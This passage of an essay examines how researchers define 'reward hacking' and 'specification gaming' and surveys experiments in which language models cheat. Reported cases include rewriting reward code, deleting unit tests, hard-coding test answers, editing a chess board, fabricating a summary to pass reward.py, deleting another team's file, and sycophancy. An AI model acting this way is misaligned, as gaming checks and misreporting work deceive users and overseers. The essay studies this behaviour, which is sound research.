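The result shows that a reversed pair of policies exists, but not that training will ever move from the better one to the worse. Both proxies are hackable under the definition, even though a boat trained on $V$ would probably learn to finish, perhaps slowly, while a boat trained on $U$ has a strong incentive to circle. Skalse and colleagues admit that the definition is "arguably too strict". They note that a behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward is rarely a concern, since an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition "canonical" but also notes its strictness. It applies the definition to only two policies, the repaired proxy's best policy and a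 reference policy, so the test becomes whether optimisation has left the designer worse off than before.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a similar comparison into their definition of reward hacking. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally. The optimised cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept the motorway moving fast but left other drivers stuck. In all five environments, the correlation held under the base policy and broke down under optimisation. In their version of the tomato grid, the true reward fell from 5.86 to 2.35.

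This definition fits the examples on Krakovna's list better than the stricter one does. It covers the circling boat, whose points tracked progress until the boat left the normal course. It's also close to what she and Kumar called an extremal effect. It excludes a "proxy" that is the true reward with its sign reversed, which Skalse and colleagues' definition would call hackable even though nobody would have chosen it as a proxy. The drawback is that someone has to choose the base policy, and that choice can change what counts as hacking.

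### The trouble with the word "reward"

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, prefers "specification gaming" for a different reason. He says that "reward hacking", as Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016, covers two behaviours. In what he calls reward optimisation, a system tries to increase its numerical reward signal, for instance by overwriting its reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, for instance by writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Turner had argued in 2022 that RL does not by its nature produce systems that seek their reward signal for its own sake. When language models began to cheat on programming tasks and people called it reward hacking, readers asked him whether he had been wrong, and he drew this distinction in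 reply.

Turner holds that almost everything observed so far is specification gaming. If people had said that models game their specifications a lot, he argues, nobody would have taken this as evidence that models want reward. His best evidence is that he drafted a post admitting that part of his 2022 prediction had failed, then remembered that the prediction wasn't about specification gaming. His confusion and his readers' questions are limited evidence, but they show that the word "reward" can mislead even a specialist who has written at length about the difference.

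A weakness of Turner's division is that a single act can fall into both categories, because reward optimisation is defined partly by motive and specification gaming by behaviour. A model may write test answers into its code to get reward, to appear successful, or just out of a habit that training reinforced. Turner accepts that different motives can produce identical behaviour and that nobody yet knows how to test reliably for the difference. He also now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned what reward is when their RL training begins.

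One reader challenged the division with a real case in which a model, asked to make a function run faster, overwrote the timer so that the measured time was zero. This looks like an attack on the reward mechanism, but it also satisfies the literal request for a low reading, so the reader concluded that the distinction might not be a natural one. Another reader suggested drawing the causal chain from the model's action to its reward and asking where the model had intervened. He regarded the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, so he did not count the case as an attack on the function itself. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, however, interfering with an input is tampering. People can therefore agree on what the model did and still disagree about what to call it. Skalse and colleagues, who treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, also find the line "somewhat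 imprecise", because a reward function could in principle penalise all tampering whose effects it can observe.

Other readers doubted that the distinction matters much in practice. They argued that a model whose goal is to complete "the task", meaning whatever the grader checks, may be about as dangerous as one whose goal is the reward signal, and that after training there may be no signal to seize. One said he often describes AI as "wanting reward" when he means only that it does what an intact reward function would score highly, and that he would change his wording if there were a natural alternative. Another reader disagreed that the distinction matters little, arguing that if developers knew a model's goal was the signal itself, protecting the reward mechanism would become more important, and they could worry less about the model having learned some unrelated goal.

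The timer case shows that the boundary is blurred, but Turner's point holds without a sharp one. "Specification gaming" describes the hard-coded test answers without implying anything about whether the model seeks reward, and "reward tampering" can still be used when a system has interfered with the reward mechanism. For a case in between, such as the timer, describing what the model changed is more informative than choosing between the names.

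## Whether the term fits sycophancy and cheating by language models

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, led by Paul Christiano, trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, and a model learned to predict their choices. Its predictions served as the reward, in place of a written formula for a good grasp. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked to the judges like a grasp. This is a clear case of specification gaming, because the judges' approval was the objective and the hand earned it without holding anything.

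Developers train language models in much the same way. Raters compare two answers, $A$ and $B$, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts their choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

Suppose raters choose an answer that flatters their own mistaken opinion over a correct one 60% of the time (an invented figure). To match their choices, the reward model has to score the flattering answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. A language model that only maximised this score would flatter every time, although the raters preferred the correct answer in 40% of comparisons. In practice, developers also penalise the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, which weakens the effect. The resulting tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy is called sycophancy.

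The comparison with the hand works only if the developers wanted something other than approval. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes treats "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms and defines them by what the person who set up the reward wanted. In April 2025, in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, he argued that sycophancy isn't reward hacking unless the average user dislikes it, and he guessed that the average user likes quite a lot of it. But the developer sets up the reward, so by his definition users' tastes settle the matter only if the developer wants nothing except satisfied users. At least one developer did want something else, since OpenAI published an explanation in 2025 of what had gone wrong with a sycophantic version of its GPT-4o model.

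The March 2026 forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* lists sycophancy as specification gaming, alongside the Lego arm and the circling boat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also count it, but as a form of "deployment specification gaming". That label is less convincing because, by their definition, an action is specification gaming only if it scores highly on an evaluation function, and an ordinary conversation after training usually has none. The term therefore fits the training that produces sycophancy better than it fits each flattering reply.

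*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Anthropic researchers led by Carson Denison, uses "specification gaming" for behaviour ranging from sycophancy to reward tampering. The researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. It could earn reward in an early task by agreeing with a user's politics, and in a later one by altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. They then tested it on a task left out of training, which gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote that code in well under 1% of trials, while a comparison model trained only to be helpful never did. The researchers designed the training tasks to reward gaming, so the experiment shows that gaming can extend from flattery to tampering, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

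### What a deployed model is gaming

Cheating after training is harder to classify. METR asked o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, to speed up a script that fine-tuned another model, without changing what the script did. As Kei recounts in *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025), o1-preview failed a few times and then wrote a script that copied the reference model and added random noise to its weights, to "simulate" fine-tuning. The model earned no reward for this, because it was being tested rather than trained.

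Byrnes was thinking of similar reports about a later OpenAI model, o3, when he asked why everyone was calling its lying and cheating "reward hacking". He wants to reserve both that term and "specification gaming" for cases where a real objective scores the behaviour highly. That includes the evolved programs on Krakovna's list, which were scored by a fitness function. But if o3 deletes a unit test (a small program that checks other code) while debugging for a user, Byrnes sees no objective on which it does well, because the user didn't want cheating and deleting a test isn't debugging. If the prompt also says "Don't cheat", the model is doing the opposite of its specification.

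He also pointed out that the name suggests a cause that nobody outside OpenAI had established. o3 might have earned reward by cheating during training, or its training might have left no way to cheat but made it so ruthless about getting results that it cheated elsewhere. He suggested plainer descriptions, such as "lying and cheating" or "loophole-finding". For at least one model, the developer has confirmed a link with training. A reply in the thread quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of writing special cases to pass tests came from reward hacking during RL.

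The fullest reply came from the same Kei, apparently Kei Nishimura-Gasparian, and part of it appears in *All of Kei's Comments + Replies*. Kei observed that people commonly use both names for undesired behaviour that scores highly on an evaluation, whether or not the evaluation is part of training. Suppose that Kei builds an automatically scored test and lends it to a friend, and a model scores highly in a way that Kei didn't want. Kei argued that it would be strange to have to ask whether the friend had used the score for training before calling this specification gaming. Kei also noticed that Krakovna's spreadsheet by then included METR's fine-tuning case, which suggests that Krakovna herself accepts examples from outside training.

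Another reader, apparently Rauno Arike, proposed using the two terms for different things, because a language model can receive a task through its prompt as well as through its reward. Kei was inclined to agree, and to use "specification gaming" for gaming any evaluation and "reward hacking" mainly for training. Kei was more hesitant about ordinary prompts with no evaluation, and said that a model that edits tests without fooling the user definitely isn't gaming a specification. The two therefore largely agree on a case like Byrnes's deleted unit test.

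Kei's usage is closer than Byrnes's opening definition to the 2020 definition by Krakovna and her colleagues, which requires an objective but doesn't mention training. Kei's usage also gives people a reason to keep both terms.

"Confusion around the term reward hacking" rejects this solution because it finds both terms ambiguous. It separates two phenomena:

- **Misspecified-reward exploitation** happens when training reinforces behaviour that scores highly on the reward function but that the developers didn't want rewarded. Nobody can diagnose it from behaviour alone, because it depends on the model, the reward function that trained it and the reward the developers should have used.
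- **Task gaming** is cheating on a task described to the model in its prompt, whatever training caused the habit. One example is a model that has to write a haiku, knows that the score depends on syllables and nature words, and begins with "tree" five times.

The two often occur together, as when a model earns training reward by overwriting tests. But a reward model might also teach a language model to overuse the word "genuinely", which is not cheating on any task. Researchers have also produced task gaming without a faulty reward, both by training on correct outcome labels and by training on documents that only discuss reward hacking. Repairing a reward function would not prevent task gaming that arose in these ways. The post suggests that developers may also need to make models less desperate to appear successful and more willing to admit failure.

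The post recommends keeping "reward hacking" for exploiting a misspecified reward. The distinction is sound, and "task gaming" covers the deleted unit test, which Kei's usage leaves without a name, but few people use "task gaming". One reader of the post noted that others already say "cheating", which covers much the same behavior and needs no explanation.

### What the experiments support

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine they had no hope of beating fairly. Some replaced Stockfish with a dummy program or overwrote the board with a winning position. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) cites figures from the third version of the study, in which o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and o1-preview tried to in 36% of its 123 runs. The older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only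 when the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

Palisade claimed to have shown specification gaming, not reward hacking, which matches the usage that Arike and Kei preferred. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* objects that the study introduces specification gaming with examples from training and then tests an objective given in a prompt. A careless reader could conclude that Palisade had found a fault in how the models were rewarded, when it had not examined their training.

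A critic in another forum discussion thought the instructions were too ambiguous to reveal much about the models. The critic gave the example of landscapers told to clear up some branches. If they also demolish a white gazebo, the client has reason to worry about them, but if they clear away an unlabelled sculpture made of branches, the client gave poor instructions. The critic thought the chess study was more like the second case. Another participant answered that nobody had ever held the boat race to that standard, and that the study was interesting because it showed roughly how bad instructions have to be before things go wrong.

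The critic's objection weakens the conclusion that such models are untrustworthy, but it doesn't weaken the case for calling their behavior "specification gaming." A model that is told only to win, and does so by editing the board, has satisfied the literal instruction without achieving what the researchers meant. The term fits better if the instruction was ambiguous, because the specification is then partly at fault.

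Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in eight settings, including customer service, sales records and programming. In the data-entry setting, a model works at a command line with three text files that should each contain a task, but one is empty. It has up to 60 turns to save its answers in a results file. The user says a program called reward.py will later check the work. The model can read this program, which checks only that every task has an answer in the right basic format. A run counts as gaming if the answers pass and the results file doesn't mention the missing task. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that an article it was supposed to summarise was missing, read reward.py and made up a summary.

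Every leading model they tested gamed at least some runs in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 least often, though all three are now old models. To find out whether training was responsible, they compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first RL training in reasoning. Kei had proposed this comparison in 2025, naming DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a possible pair. In all four pairs, the second model gamed its task between 32% and 170% more often. These are relative increases, so a model that had gamed 10% of runs would now game between 13% and 27%. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in the coding settings (a 301% increase) and rose by 43% in the others.

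The consistent rise is good evidence that this kind of training makes cheating more common on tasks outside training, and so that reward hacking and task gaming are linked in practice. It doesn't show that the models had cheated during training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of reinforced cheats from the effect of the general style of reasoning that RL teaches, which leaves Byrnes's alternative open. Some of the rise may also come from greater ability, because the earlier models struggled with complicated settings such as data entry and couldn't always get far enough to cheat. In one pair, the developers had also combined RL with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

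Their attempts to stop the gaming are relevant to the complaint about ambiguity. When the prompt told models to skip any data-entry task they couldn't solve, fabrication fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which still fabricated in 7% of runs. Much of the cheating in that setting therefore depended on a gap in the instructions. Telling models not to hard-code test answers made less difference in the programming settings, where one of the tests demands a wrong answer. A model that hard-codes answers anyway is disobeying its prompt, as in the situation Byrnes described. But it also passes the tests, so an evaluation scores it highly and Kei's usage covers it.

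Later experiments show that cheating can vary a great deal without any change in training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied even a cheat labelled as rejected. Vaid calls this behaviour "reward hacking", but the differences came from what the agents read, so "task gaming" describes it more accurately. The experiments don't explain why the models cheated so readily, and training may well be the reason.

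The UK government's AI Security Institute avoids both terms and speaks of "cheating", which it defines as reaching a goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or explicitly banned by the rules. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute gave each model 475 runs at cybersecurity tasks that involved finding a hidden "flag". GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of them and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. Specification gaming means following the letter of a specification, so breaking an explicit rule counts only if the specification is the check for the flag and doesn't include the written rules. The institute's definition of cheating covers the behaviour in either case.

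The security company Gray Swan uses the older name, "reward hacking", even more broadly. The "Reward Hacking" benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes one failure in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Amodei and colleagues would probably have classed this as a harmful side effect, like the broken vase, and not as reward hacking. Gray Swan counts it as reward hacking but measures sycophancy in a different benchmark, even though sycophancy fits the older, training-based definition quite well. The rates are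 useful for comparing how agents behave, but they can't show whether a faulty training reward caused the cheating.

"Confusion around the term reward hacking" concedes that the line between exploiting a training reward and gaming a task would blur in a model that had come to care about pleasing whatever graded it, but its author knew of no such model in March 2026. Such a model might flatter people during training because it had worked out that flattery was an easy way to score well. By the post's definition, this would not quite be task gaming, since the model would have inferred the task and the scoring instead of reading about them in a prompt. If the model also treated a test after training much like a training reward, Kei's case for calling both kinds of cheating "specification gaming" would be stronger. According to the post, there are reasons to think that no such model will appear,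 and people should keep the distinction anyway because it holds for current models.
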